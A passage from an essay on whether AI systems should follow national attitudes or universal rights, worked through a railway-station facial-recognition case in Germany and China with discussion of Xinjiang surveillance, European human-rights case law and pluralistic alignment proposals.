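2. A majority that accepts the cameras has no such authority from the passengers who object.
3. So the majority's acceptance doesn't waive those passengers' right.

A face gate can respect this right if travellers are free to use a staffed gate instead, but live facial recognition can't, because it scans everyone. If 67 percent of passengers accept the scan, they have at most waived the right for themselves, not for the other passengers.

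The right isn't absolute, so one objecting passenger can't stop the search for the child. A strong enough reason can override the objection, and a child's life is one. The number of people who approve is a different kind of consideration. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who described rights as "trumps" over collective goals, separated personal preferences, which concern what someone wants for themselves, from external preferences, which concern how other people should fare. A passenger who wants the cameras because she fears robbery has a personal preference, and her safety belongs in the proportionality test. One who wants them so that the police can keep an eye on Muslims has an external preference, and counting it would give Muslims less protection because others dislike them. Counting the answers to "do you accept facial recognition?" adds the two kinds of preference together.

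The argument assumes that passengers have a right to privacy, which a relativist denies. But a developer who accepts that right can't treat a favourable survey as permission to ignore it.

### Those who accept and those who bear it

The Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region of north-western China, number about 12 million, less than 1 percent of the country's population. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) uses government and corporate records to trace surveillance equipment in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) puts the number of procurement records at more than 300,000. Police bureaus were the main buyers, and they were acquiring biometric systems that use AI. Kondi links these purchases to the Communist Party's doctrine of the "Five Poisons", which classes ethnic and religious minorities, along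 with democracy activists, as existential threats. Purchase records don't show how officers used a particular camera, but they are the state's own documents, so they can't be dismissed as claims made by its critics.

ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes what happened to a student, Vera Zhou, under one such system in the summer of 2019. At a shopping mall checkpoint, she scanned her identity card and looked into the camera. An alarm went off and guards pulled her aside. Outside her own police precinct, she usually claimed that she had left her card at home and acted like a wealthy student from the Han majority who couldn't be bothered with face scans, but this time she forgot.

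Attracting police attention in Xinjiang could have terrible consequences. OHCHR (2022) interviewed 26 people who had been in what the government called vocational training centres. Two-thirds reported treatment in the centres, or on the way to them, that would amount to torture or other ill-treatment. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) describes a decade of repression amounting to crimes against humanity. China rejects such findings. It said the UN assessment "distorts China's laws and policies" and interferes in its internal affairs (quoted in WorldECR, 2022).

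A national survey would barely show any of this. A representative sample of 1,500 people in China would include about a dozen Uyghurs. If 67 percent of everyone else accepted facial recognition and no Uyghurs did, the national figure would fall by about half a percentage point.

Polling people in Xinjiang instead would not reliably show what Uyghurs think, because the region also has a large Han population and few Uyghurs could safely tell a pollster that they object. A defender of national adaptation could sensibly rule out discriminatory uses whatever the public thinks of them, but that would be the kind of standard universalists are asking for.

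Xinjiang is an extreme case, and the worst wrongs there are persecution and detention rather than the loss of privacy itself, so we can't conclude from it that scanning everyone alike at Shijiazhuang station violates anyone's rights. The argument about waiving rights still applies at Shijiazhuang, but a passenger who objects there usually has less to lose, so a weaker reason might justify the scan.

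### Preferences that adapt to the options

Universalists also question how much even sincere acceptance counts as evidence, because it may be an adaptive preference, one shaped by limited options. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox sincerely no longer wants the grapes, but that doesn't justify keeping them out of reach. Elster distinguishes this unnoticed change in preference from learning and from deliberate change, as when a Stoic trains herself to want less. His rough test for an adaptive preference is whether it would reverse if more options became available.

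The economist Amartya Sen worried that people in lasting hardship limit their desires to what seems possible, so their satisfaction hides what they lack. He often cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 percent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of widows, although widows in India were generally worse off. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who apparently felt no anger about their condition until a government programme encouraged them to discuss it. Sen and Nussbaum conclude that one should look at what people can do and be as well as what they say they want.

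A passenger who says she accepts the cameras could have adapted in this sense. She could also be resigned, still preferring not to be scanned but seeing no point in objecting, or she could be hiding her opinion. List experiments can detect only the last of these, because an adapted passenger answers truthfully. The demand for an alternative to face scans in Nandu's survey fits resignation better than adaptation, because people who had fully adapted would have stopped wanting one.

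The nearest thing to international evidence is *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025), which compared an expert index of democracy with online surveys of 48,340 adults in 47 countries. Acceptance of AI was higher where democracy scores were lower. On their own, the scores accounted for about 49 percent of the variation between countries, far more than the 10 percent for support for surveillance in the World Values Survey. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people used to opaque decisions by the authorities may come to demand fewer explanations from machines.

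The surveys didn't ask about opaque decisions, so that explanation is a conjecture. Adjusting for factors such as age, education, income and knowledge of AI shrank the estimated link between democracy and acceptance by about two-thirds. The link persisted when the researchers used democracy scores from 2017, so recent AI is unlikely to have caused the whole pattern by weakening democracy. But Kiss and Rosa-García warn that these are correlations. Fear could raise reported acceptance in repressive countries. People there may also have good reasons to welcome AI, rather than having learned to want only what they can get. Someone who has had to bribe an official for a permit may reasonably expect better from a machine.

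To show that people's acceptance is adaptive, a study would have to follow the same people while their options change, and no such study seems to exist. If a Chinese station opened staffed gates and regular passengers then became less accepting of the scanners without learning anything new about the technology, their earlier acceptance would count as adaptive under Elster's test.

### When surveillance shapes the opinion that justifies it

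Surveillance may also itself create some of the public's acceptance of it. Suppose 60 percent of a public accepts the cameras and 40 percent opposes them. If half of the opponents stop speaking up because they fear identification, supporters will make up 75 percent of those still talking (60 out of 80). Other people hear fewer objections, some conclude there is little to object to, and acceptance rises in the next survey. The government then cites that survey when it adds more cameras.

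There is good evidence for the first step. OHCHR cites a Norwegian survey in which 39 percent said they would avoid words and phrases that the police monitor. Romero (2026), in *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance*, draws on a study of 84 countries and territories that she led as UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of assembly. In nearly every region, activists assumed somebody was watching them. Some organisations had withdrawn from public debate or deleted their websites and archives to protect their staff. Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds* reports that the study used testimony from 152 activists. The European Union's reply to Romero, *HRC62* (2026), noted that surveillance affects both how freely people express themselves and whether they take part.

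The later steps have much less support. Activists are more likely to be targeted than ordinary passengers, so their testimony can't show that the wider public came to like surveillance. JURIST's *UN rights experts concerned over increasing use of intrusive surveillance technologies* quotes UN experts' warning that pervasive surveillance has become "increasingly normalised", but surveillance could become common without becoming popular. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* finds that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import technologies such as facial recognition. In those countries, at least, it seems doubtful that public demand came before the technology.

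Williams held that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power being justified produced that acceptance. One could object that every institution shapes opinions about itself. People who grow up with compulsory schooling mostly approve of it, and that doesn't discredit their approval. But surveillance can stop its critics from speaking, which schools don't usually do. The argument for discounting approval of surveillance has less force where critics can campaign against the cameras without fear, as they can in Germany.

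### Particular histories and "Asian values"

Critics of universal standards usually object that the right to privacy is itself local, and that universalists may be passing off the habits of one civilisation as everyone's rights. Two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, wrote the best-known early defence of the right in 1890, partly in response to newspaper gossip and portable cameras. When the UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule. The Chinese word for privacy, *yinsi*, long suggested a shameful secret.

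The history is a good reason to look for bias in how lawyers define the right, but it can't show that the right is invalid elsewhere, just as algebra's particular history doesn't limit where algebra is valid. The 1948 declaration also had non-Western authors, including the Chinese diplomat P. C. Chang. Whatever *yinsi* once suggested, most respondents in Nandu's survey worried about leaks of their personal data.

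In the 1990s, politicians such as Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Mahathir Mohamad of Malaysia argued that Asian societies put order, family and community before individual liberty, and that this had helped their economies grow. In the Bangkok Declaration of 1993, Asian governments accepted that human rights are universal but wanted them considered in light of "national and regional particularities". An official could defend the station cameras in the same way, by arguing that Chinese people value public order more than Germans do.

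Sen replied in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997) that Asia, where most of the world's people live, has no single set of values that distinguishes it from the West. The Indian emperor Ashoka promoted religious tolerance in the third century BC, and Confucius advised telling a ruler the truth even if it offends him. Western tradition includes Plato and Augustine, who gave little support to individual liberty. Sen also found little evidence that authoritarian rule helps growth. The South Korean dissident Kim Dae-jung, who later became president, had already answered Lee in 1994 by pointing to Asia's own democratic ideas, such as Mencius's view that people may overthrow a bad king.

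Sen refutes the claim that a whole continent rejects liberty. His reply is less effective against a modest claim about the present, since Ashoka's edicts aren't evidence of how much today's Chinese public values order. The average person in China may give order more weight, but a community's shared values don't explain why the objecting passenger, who doesn't share them, has to submit to the scan.

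### Is it condescending to call a preference adaptive?

A woman in Shijiazhuang might say that she likes the cameras because she can walk home safely at night. A foreigner who tells her that she has merely adapted to her circumstances is being rude and may well be wrong. That explanation is also easy to apply selectively. Americans who don't mind private companies collecting their data may have adapted to having little choice, and Germans' suspicion of cameras may owe as much to their past as to careful thought.

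The philosopher Uma Narayan made a similar complaint about Western writers who treat veiled women as dupes and overlook their reasoning. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), she describes women of a Sufi community in Old Delhi who disliked some aspects of veiling but valued the respect and standing it brought them. They knew they were making the best of limited options.

Sen and Nussbaum can reply that adaptation affects how strong a person's answer is as evidence, and doesn't imply that the person is foolish. The proper response is to give people more options, as the staffed gates would, and ask them again. Still, a developer who discounts Chinese answers as adaptive but takes German answers at face value needs evidence about both publics, and nobody has it. The claim that a majority can't waive other people's rights doesn't depend on such evidence, because it applies even if everyone who accepts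 the cameras is free, well informed and sensible.

### Privacy against safety

Universalists also disagree among themselves, because safety is a universal concern. At an error rate of half a percent, the station's system would wrongly flag about 180,000 passengers a year. Suppose it also found 20 missing people. Two universalists could agree on those numbers, on Article 17 and on every test, and still disagree about whether the result is proportionate. OHCHR has called for a moratorium on such systems in public places until safeguards exist, while the German parliament has authorised them for special dangers.

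Universalism rules out some answers about the cameras without giving an AI system a single correct one. Nobody who accepts the tests can defend a watchlist of peaceful protesters, or extra scans of one ethnic group because the majority fears its members. Between those cases and the search for a kidnapped child, people who share the same standard can weigh it differently, so different rules in two countries don't by themselves show that one of them rejects privacy.

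### Agreement for different reasons

Universal standards would look less like an imposition if people could reach them from their own traditions. In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1999), the philosopher Charles Taylor proposes that societies agree on norms of conduct while disagreeing about why those norms are right. One of his examples is a reform movement in Thai Buddhism that bases its support for democracy and human rights on non-violence and individual responsibility for enlightenment, without the Western language of dignity. The Sudanese legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im argues that such agreement requires both debate within each culture about how to interpret its own tradition and dialogue between cultures. He thinks outsiders can support the internal debate but must not try to run it.

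Several traditions contain grounds for a norm against spying. The Quran forbids it. In a story often retold by Muslim scholars, the caliph Umar climbs over a wall and catches a man drinking wine, and the man answers that Umar has committed the worse offences by spying and by entering without permission. In the *Analects*, a governor praises a son who reported his father for stealing a sheep, and Confucius replies that in his country fathers and sons cover for each other. The first story rests on God's command, the second on family loyalty, and a German lawyer would probably appeal to individual autonomy. All three could be grounds for opposing a state that turns every household into a source of information.

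They might not agree about the station. The caliph was in a private house, and the son was protecting a relative, while the cameras watch strangers in a public hall. Such agreement tends to be strongest on general norms and weaker on specific cases. It also can't be what makes the norm valid, because the right would then still depend on acceptance, by traditions instead of survey respondents. But it can be used to answer the charge of imposition, since people who find a norm in their own tradition aren't just taking orders from a foreign company.

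### Aspirations instead of preferences

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, apply a universalist approach directly to AI. They argue that developers should align it to what people aspire to rather than to aggregated human preferences, because even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often damage the societies that hold them. One of their examples is *wasta*, the use of personal connections in the Middle East. In the World Values Survey, roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job this way was common. Kazeev and Phan call such behaviour a rational adaptation to bad institutions, and warn that an AI system that helped people "adapt" to local hiring would entrench it. The mechanism is plausible, but the figure is weak support, because people can say a practice is common without approving of it. Their figure on bribery is better evidence,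 since fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe on duty is never justifiable.

Kazeev and Phan would fix four goals everywhere. The system should be competent, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They chose these goals because each has a benchmark outside public opinion. For instance, a statement can be checked against the facts, and advice can be judged by its results. As long as it meets these goals, the system may adapt its language, its manners, and its advice on value trade-offs that no benchmark can decide.

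In the station case, a system with the four goals would give the operator the true error rate in both countries and refuse to invent evidence that the cameras are necessary. But privacy isn't one of the goals. Weighing it against safety seems to be the kind of trade-off on which Kazeev and Phan would let advice vary between populations, or have the system set out the range of reasonable views. So although their paper argues against following preferences, it could permit national adaptation on this question.

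Lawfulness doesn't identify which harms an AI system should refuse to support. Kazeev and Phan use the word to mean that the authorities apply rules predictably and impersonally, whatever a particular statute contains. That standard would condemn much of what happened in Xinjiang, where OHCHR found vague definitions of extremism and courts that lacked independence. But if a clear, published law ordered the police to scan every member of one minority, and they enforced it exactly as written, the law would be predictable. It would also be "impersonal" if that word rules out only favours for friends, but not if it also rules out different treatment of whole groups. Kazeev and Phan say that a system may still refuse lawful but harmful requests, but none of their four goals identifies which harms count. The same problem arises with caste segregation, which they clearly want AI to reject. In a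 place where segregation was legal, a system could describe it accurately, honestly and competently without rejecting it.

Supporters of universal standards could add the Article 17 tests to the floor, though this would make it less clear-cut. Researchers can check whether a law exists, whether cameras reduce crime and whether a milder method works as well, which covers legality and much of necessity. But no measurement can settle proportionality, which depends on how much privacy a given amount of safety is worth. Even an imprecise test, though, would give the system a reason to refuse to build an ethnic watchlist in any country, even where the watchlist was legal and popular.

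## Fixed limits with room for local variation

A *fixed limit* is a rule of conduct that an AI system follows in every country, whatever the local majority prefers, such as refusing to build an ethnic watchlist. A position between relativism and strict uniformity would give a system a few fixed limits and let local attitudes count within them. Its supporters have to say how much may vary and who decides. European judges have dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s, including in cases about police databases and facial recognition.

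### The margin of appreciation

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, a larger body than the EU. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A state may interfere with it only if the law allows it and the interference is "necessary in a democratic society" for an aim such as preventing crime. The *margin of appreciation* is the latitude the court leaves states in applying a shared right.

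The margin can be wide. In *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976), the court let England punish the publisher of a schoolchildren's handbook with a frank chapter on sex, although the book was on sale in several other European countries. The judges reasoned that Europe had no uniform view of morals and that national authorities were better placed to judge what their own society needed.

In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the judges said the margin is narrower when a right is crucial to someone's intimate life or identity, and wider when member states disagree about how important an interest is or how best to protect it. It also depends on the kind of interference and its purpose. To find out whether states agreed, the judges compared laws and official practice, not opinion polls.

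The British police had kept the fingerprints and DNA of two people without convictions. A court had acquitted one of attempted robbery, and prosecutors had dropped a harassment case against the other. The law let the police indefinitely keep the fingerprints and DNA of anyone they had suspected of a recordable offence, however minor.

The government argued that this solved crimes. Of 181,000 DNA profiles the police would previously have had to destroy on request, 8,251 (about 4.6 percent) later matched material from crime scenes. The matches involved 13,079 offences, including 109 murders. The judges accepted that the larger database helped, but the figures didn't show how many matches led to convictions or depended on keeping everyone's data forever. In most of the individual cases the government cited, the suspect's DNA had matched an older crime-scene sample. The police could have made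 those matches and then destroyed the suspect's profile.

England, Wales and Northern Ireland also appeared to be the only places in the Council of Europe with such a broad rule. Even Scotland kept the DNA of unconvicted people only if they were adults charged with violent or sexual offences, and for three years, with a possible two-year extension. The government replied that Britain led Europe in using DNA, so comparisons with less advanced countries meant little. The judges disagreed and held that a state claiming a pioneer role "bears special responsibility for striking the right balance". The consensus among other states narrowed Britain's margin. *S and Marper v UK*, a summary by the legal charity JUSTICE, reports the conclusion that Britain had "overstepped any acceptable margin of appreciation".

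*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) applied Article 8 to facial recognition. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a well-known protester. Human Rights Guide's *Glukhin v. Russia* describes how the police used facial recognition to identify him from photographs and a video on Telegram, and then to find him on the underground, where they arrested him. The European Court of Human Rights (2023), in its press summary, called this "particularly intrusive" because his peaceful demonstration had endangered nobody. Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention on 16 September 2022, before the judgment, but Strasbourg Observers (2024), a blog about the court, notes that his detention came before that date.

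The judges also held that live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification. Some searches at stations could still meet that standard, since finding a kidnapped child is far more pressing than finding someone who carried a cardboard figure. But at least 25 of the court's 46 member states are now bound by the EU's ban on live recognition by the police, which has narrow exceptions. That is some evidence of a consensus, so a European state that wants to scan its stations permanently should expect a narrow margin of appreciation.

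### Does the margin let states escape the right?

Some critics think the margin defeats the purpose of having rights. Judge Jan De Meyer argued in a 1997 partial dissent that the court should abandon the concept because states shouldn't decide which restrictions are acceptable. The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti (1999) argued that the margin is especially dangerous for minorities, because judges who defer to national institutions are usually deferring to the majority that controls those institutions.

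The critics have a good example in *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010). Irish law banned abortion except to save the woman's life. The judges acknowledged that most member states allowed it on wider grounds, which would normally have narrowed the margin. But they upheld the ban against two of the three women who complained, citing the profound moral views of the Irish people. In effect, the two women's rights depended on what other Irish people thought at the time. In 2018, about 66 percent of voters chose to repeal the constitutional clause behind the ban.

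Defenders reply that the court reviews the state's initial assessment and makes the final decision. Britain relied on its margin in the DNA case and lost. Ireland lost to the third woman, who had cancer and feared for her life, because it gave her no workable way to find out whether she qualified for a lawful abortion. National authorities also know local conditions better than judges in Strasbourg. Some lawyers think the court defers too little. The British legal blog Head of Legal called the DNA judgment "far too interventionist" and a large database amply justified.

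The reply is more convincing for surveillance, where the judges tested the British government's evidence in detail, than for public morals, where a majority's opinion came close to defining other people's rights. One way to limit the damage is Benvenisti's distinction, which allows some latitude when a rule affects the whole population in similar ways but none when a majority burdens a minority. A search for a kidnapped child affects all passengers in roughly the same way, while a watchlist of Uyghurs or peaceful protesters targets particular groups.

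### What may vary in an AI system, and who decides

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that developers shouldn't build the true moral theory into AI even if they could find it. Reasonable people would still disagree about it, so developers would be imposing it on those who reject it. Gabriel looks instead for principles that people with different values could all accept, each for their own reasons.

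One proposal, close to national adaptation, is to align AI with the principles of justice each society endorses. Gabriel thinks this can work only up to a point. Some societies widely support oppressive practices, and AI may need limits there despite public opinion. Even decent societies come into conflict over what they think is right. Governments have also never fully managed to divide the internet by country, and the same may be true of AI.

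Gabriel considers three fairer ways to choose principles. The first is to start from human rights, which have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. The rights would be the same everywhere, and other matters could vary. But people who endorse the same right can still disagree about what it requires. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found they converged on five principles, including privacy, but with large differences in how people interpreted them.

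The second is a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society. At the station, they wouldn't know whether they would be the parent of a missing child, an ordinary commuter or one of the people wrongly flagged. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea in five studies with 2,508 participants. People behind the veil more often chose principles for AI that gave priority to the worst-off, and more often endorsed them on reflection. This is encouraging, but helping the worst-off is a different problem from weighing privacy against safety.

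The third is to combine people's views, for example by voting. Suppose passengers fall into three equal groups, which rank the options as follows:

- no scanning, then emergency searches, then permanent scanning
- emergency searches, then permanent scanning, then no scanning
- permanent scanning, then no scanning, then emergency searches (perhaps because they think brief searches are expensive and find few people)

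Two-thirds of passengers prefer no scanning to emergency searches, two-thirds prefer emergency searches to permanent scanning, and two-thirds prefer permanent scanning to none. Each option loses to another, so even perfect data on these preferences wouldn't reveal a single policy that the public wants, and somebody would have to choose a rule for breaking the tie.

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) reject the view that AI should simply follow human intentions, or be helpful, honest and harmless. They think such goals give too little guidance and don't justify a system's actions to the people it affects. They would instead align AI with principles that result from a fair process, and those principles could vary with the context. This improves on those goals in the station example, where the passengers aren't the users. A fair process would have to take the passengers'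 claims seriously, so the railway couldn't decide alone.

Kazeev and Phan warn that negotiation between people who hold harmful values may endorse those values. If most participants want extra scans of a minority, a process that gives everyone an equal vote could approve them. One can reply that such a process is unfair because it doesn't give the minority's claims due weight. That seems right, but it means that fairness already limits what the participants may decide.

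*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a model to reflect different values, and these ways have very different results at the station.

An *Overton pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, so whoever defines "reasonable" decides what the user hears. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers could require a minimum level of public support. With a threshold of 10 percent, a model would include opposition to facial recognition in Germany, where 31 percent oppose it, but not in China, where 9 percent do. The Chinese operator would not hear the objection, even though it might be correct. A model should therefore include views because of the reasons for them, not only because they are popular locally.

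A *steerable* model answers from a perspective that the user or the company deploying it can choose, such as that of a religion, a political theory or a country. National adaptation is steering by country. But someone must decide which perspectives to allow before anyone can choose one. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broad categories can produce stereotypes.

A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. On the general question about facial recognition, it would give an approving answer in 38 percent of its conversations with German operators, an opposing answer in 31 percent and a neutral one in the rest. That might be useful for predicting survey results, but an operator who asked for advice would get an answer that depended on chance.

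*Positive Alignment* gives users and communities the most control. Its fixed limits would keep AI systems safe and cooperative everywhere, and protect the conditions communities need to deliberate and change their minds. Within those limits, people could choose the values that guide their own AI, and groups that disagreed could leave and make a separate version. Many institutions would share oversight. The paper contrasts this with China, where the law requires generative AI to align with the "core socialist values" set by the Communist Party.

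The freedom to choose an AI system protects the people who use the system much better than it protects other people. A school or a religious community that wants a different AI tutor can switch to one. But passengers can't make their own version of the station's cameras, and many can't avoid the station.

### Which local views should count?

A system that allows for local variation could learn about it from polls, laws, court rulings, citizens' assemblies or the user. Polls reach the most people but are a poor guide to specific decisions. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* uses data from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Their answers to abstract questionnaires only weakly predicted which values they would put first in a concrete situation, and those priorities could reverse from one topic to another.

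The user's wishes should settle matters that mainly affect the user, such as the level of detail in a report, but they can't settle what the railway may do to passengers.

Unlike polls, assemblies let participants hear evidence and change their minds. They can also help write rules for AI. *Positive Alignment* describes a project in which a demographically representative group of about 1,000 people contributed to a public constitution for a language model. The resulting model showed less social bias and did equally well on benchmarks. For the station, a smaller group of passengers could spend several days with police officers, engineers and people the software had wrongly flagged. The group's recommendation would deserve more weight than a poll, but it wouldn't have legal force unless a parliament gave it that authority.

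Laws and court rulings have that authority. Courts also allow one person with a good case to defeat a government, as the passenger Glukhin did, whereas a lone objector usually loses under the other methods. This depends on independent judges, so a ruling deserves less trust in a country where the government controls the courts.

Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, explain why people often accept decisions by officials they never elected. Such decisions are typically under indirect democratic oversight, and the officials can give reasons that others can challenge. A national average largely fails this standard because it doesn't come with reasons and a passenger can't appeal against it.

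In its Glukhin judgment, the European Court of Human Rights quotes guidelines by a Council of Europe committee that call for a democratic debate about live facial recognition in public places. The guidelines also advise public authorities not to rely, as a rule, on consent to facial recognition, because the authorities have so much more power than the people they scan. If a person's own consent isn't a good enough basis for scanning them, other people's answers to a survey are an even weaker one.

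### When the law and the polls disagree

The EU's ban on live recognition by the police binds every member state except Denmark and, in part, Ireland, whatever their publics think. If 70 percent of people in a country bound by the ban wanted the police to scan every station all year round, its parliament still couldn't authorise it. The law can also permit more than the public accepts. Germany's parliament authorised some police use of the technology, although only 38 percent of Germans in the 2019 survey accepted government use of it. Experts can disagree with both the law and the public. The European Data Protection Board, a body of data-protection regulators, wrote in guidelines quoted in the Glukhin judgment that remote biometric identification in public "does not have a place in a democratic society". It called for a general ban, but lawmakers allowed exceptions.

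China's 2025 rules match public opinion more closely on identity checks at the ticket gate than on cameras in the concourse. An operator may not make facial recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work as well, unless other state rules provide otherwise. Most respondents in Nandu's survey wanted a similar alternative. But for cameras in public places, the rules mainly require a public-security purpose and clear signs. They don't give passengers a way to cross the concourse without being scanned.

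An AI system told to follow Chinese attitudes would therefore favour offering an alternative to the scan, while a system told to follow Chinese law would let the operator proceed without one.

### The station, job by job

Four fixed limits are enough to decide most of the station case. In either country, the AI system:

- gives accurate information about the technology, including its errors
- doesn't help to find people because of their ethnicity, religion or peaceful political activity
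- helps with live scanning only for a specific, serious purpose and a limited time
- does so only if someone independent of the police, or the system itself, can check who is on the list

Within these limits, countries can differ on which crimes are serious enough, how long a search may last, and whether to allow live recognition. The system should follow national law on these points if that law stays within the limits, and should explain the main objections to it. The limits lead to the following decisions.

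| Job | Germany | China | What survey data can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Explain the error rate, the law and likely public reactions | The same, using Chinese law and reactions | The forecast of public reactions |
| Advise | Recommend against permanent scanning; any live system should stay off until a lawful search | Recommend against permanent scanning; offer staffed gates and allow only one-off searches | Practical planning and the estimate of harm |
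| Build | A system that works only during authorised searches | A face gate with a staffed alternative, but no live system for police lists | Nothing |
| Operate | Authorised searches only | A one-off search for a missing child, but no permanent police list | Nothing |

Informing the operators is the AI system's easiest job. It should tell both of them how many passengers a day the software would wrongly flag. It can also report what surveys found, along with the surveys' weaknesses. It shouldn't tell the Chinese operator that the public has consented, or the German operator that low acceptance makes the project illegal.

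**Advising** involves more judgement, but the system should still advise both operators against permanent scanning and suggest that they try less intrusive measures first. The European Data Protection Board suggests extra staff, more frequent patrols and better street lighting, depending on the purpose. If an operator asks whether emergency searches are worth having, the system can set out the reasonable views, because people who accept the same limits can disagree about this.

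**Building** is where the two countries differ most. German police need independent approval for searches, so the AI system can design software that needs an authorisation to start and deletes the scans afterwards. In China, the records Kondi studied show police buying biometric systems under a doctrine that treats religious minorities and democracy activists as threats. The operator can't guarantee that the police will keep such people off the list, and no independent court is likely to stop them. The AI system should therefore decline to build live recognition for the police there, though it can still help with a gate that compares passengers with their own tickets, if a staffed gate is open beside it.

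This makes the system more cautious in China, where surveys find more acceptance, than in Germany, because China lacks reliable independent checks. By the same rule, the system should refuse to build a similar tool for the Moscow police, and would have to refuse the German police if parliament abolished independent approval. It could help a Chinese operator if reliable checks developed there.

Operating a face-search tool gives an AI system direct power over passengers, but it can also give the system more control over the tool's use than building it does. Suppose a child disappears at either station and staff can't find the child using a photograph. The AI system could search for that one face for three hours, make sure nobody else was on the list, and then stop. If it had built the tool and handed it over instead, whoever received it could search for anyone the next day.

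At an error rate of half a percent, scanning 15,000 people in those three hours would produce 75 false alerts, although a list with only one face should produce far fewer. Two people should check each alert before anyone approaches a passenger. The system should also log every search, and independent reviewers should be able to inspect the log. The Russian monitoring group OVD-Info found, in a report quoted in the Glukhin judgment, that police never openly admitted using facial recognition in their files on detained protesters, which made its use hard to challenge.

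Swapping the two countries' survey results tests how much these decisions depend on them. If 67 percent of Germans and 38 percent of Chinese people accepted facial recognition, the estimated number of passengers who don't accept it would fall in Germany and rise in China. The railways might plan different information campaigns or numbers of staffed gates, but the system would still build and operate the same things in each country.

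Survey evidence about harm could matter more than evidence about approval. In the Home Office survey, 4 percent of people said they would completely avoid an area with live recognition. If passengers did the same, a station with 100,000 passengers a day would lose 4,000. If good evidence showed that 1 percent would stay away in one country and 15 percent in another, that could justify different advice in a borderline case, such as a week-long search for a violent suspect. The advice would differ because more people would lose access to the station, not because fewer people approved of the cameras.

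### Do the limits smuggle in universalism?

Critics can object that this isn't an intermediate position, because someone has chosen the limits and applied them to every country, including those that never agreed to them. Calling the rest "local variation" may only hide this.

The objection is partly correct. If people defend the second limit by saying that nobody anywhere should face a police search because of their religion, they are making a universalist claim and should admit it. *Positive Alignment* accepts that developers can't find a "view from nowhere", and that any choice of values will seem mistaken or even harmful to many people. But universalism doesn't require identical conduct everywhere, so the local variation is still real. One German city can reject emergency searches and another can allow them without either breaking the limits.

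Kazeev and Phan concede that their four goals come from a particular tradition, but they rely on outside benchmarks to make the goals less dependent on culture. This works for the error rate, which engineers can measure, but not for the rule against religious watchlists, because no measurement can show that such a list is wrong. That rule needs a moral argument, and the strongest one available is that a majority has no authority to give up other people's rights.

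A relativist could accept the same limits for a different reason, which is that they apply only to the developer's system and not to everyone in China. A company can refuse to build a watchlist because doing so would violate its own standards, just as an engineer can refuse a job without claiming the right to ban it. This defence is weaker if the company is the only possible supplier, since its refusal would then decide what the country can have. It also leaves the company free to choose worse standards, so a universalist would want limits that don't depend on the company's choice.

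A policy of doing what the majority in each country accepts is also one rule for the whole world, and many people reject it, including those who think religious law or individual rights should take priority over majority opinion. Its supporters have to defend it as a better rule, just as supporters of fixed limits do.

The harder disagreement is about where the limits end. The four limits above prohibit permanent scanning, but some people who care about privacy would allow it at a station with frequent attacks, and others would prohibit even the three-hour search. In the Irish abortion case, experienced judges also disagreed about how much a country should decide for itself. A developer can publish its limits with its reasons, let people in the affected countries challenge them, and change a limit when the challengers have the better argument, but it can't settle the disagreement by calling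 its limits neutral.

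## How AI models are adapted to countries, and how well it works

A developer who wanted a model to follow national attitudes could name the country in the model's instructions, prompt it in the country's language, or train it on survey answers or written principles. The effect of training remains when nobody mentions the country, because training changes the model itself, while the first two methods change only its input.

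### How the methods work

The railway's software supplier might adapt a language model to Germany by putting one sentence, such as "Answer as a typical German would", before the operator's question. The model generates each word based on the text before it, so mentioning Germany makes it more likely to write what its training data associates with Germans. The supplier can strengthen the effect by adding examples, such as five survey questions with the percentage of Germans who chose each answer.

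The associations a model has with a country may be stereotypes. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked an Anthropic model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. Told to answer as someone from Russia would, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9 percent, although only about 31 percent of Russians choose that answer. It gave "morally acceptable" 0.5 percent, while 42.1 percent of Russians choose it.

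Using the local language is a less direct way to adapt a model. If the operator in Shijiazhuang writes in Chinese, the model may draw more on what it learned from Chinese text, including the views of the people who wrote it. But many languages are spoken in more than one country, and a question in Spanish could come from any of a dozen countries in the WVS. A model that learned mostly from English text may also express English speakers' views in Chinese.

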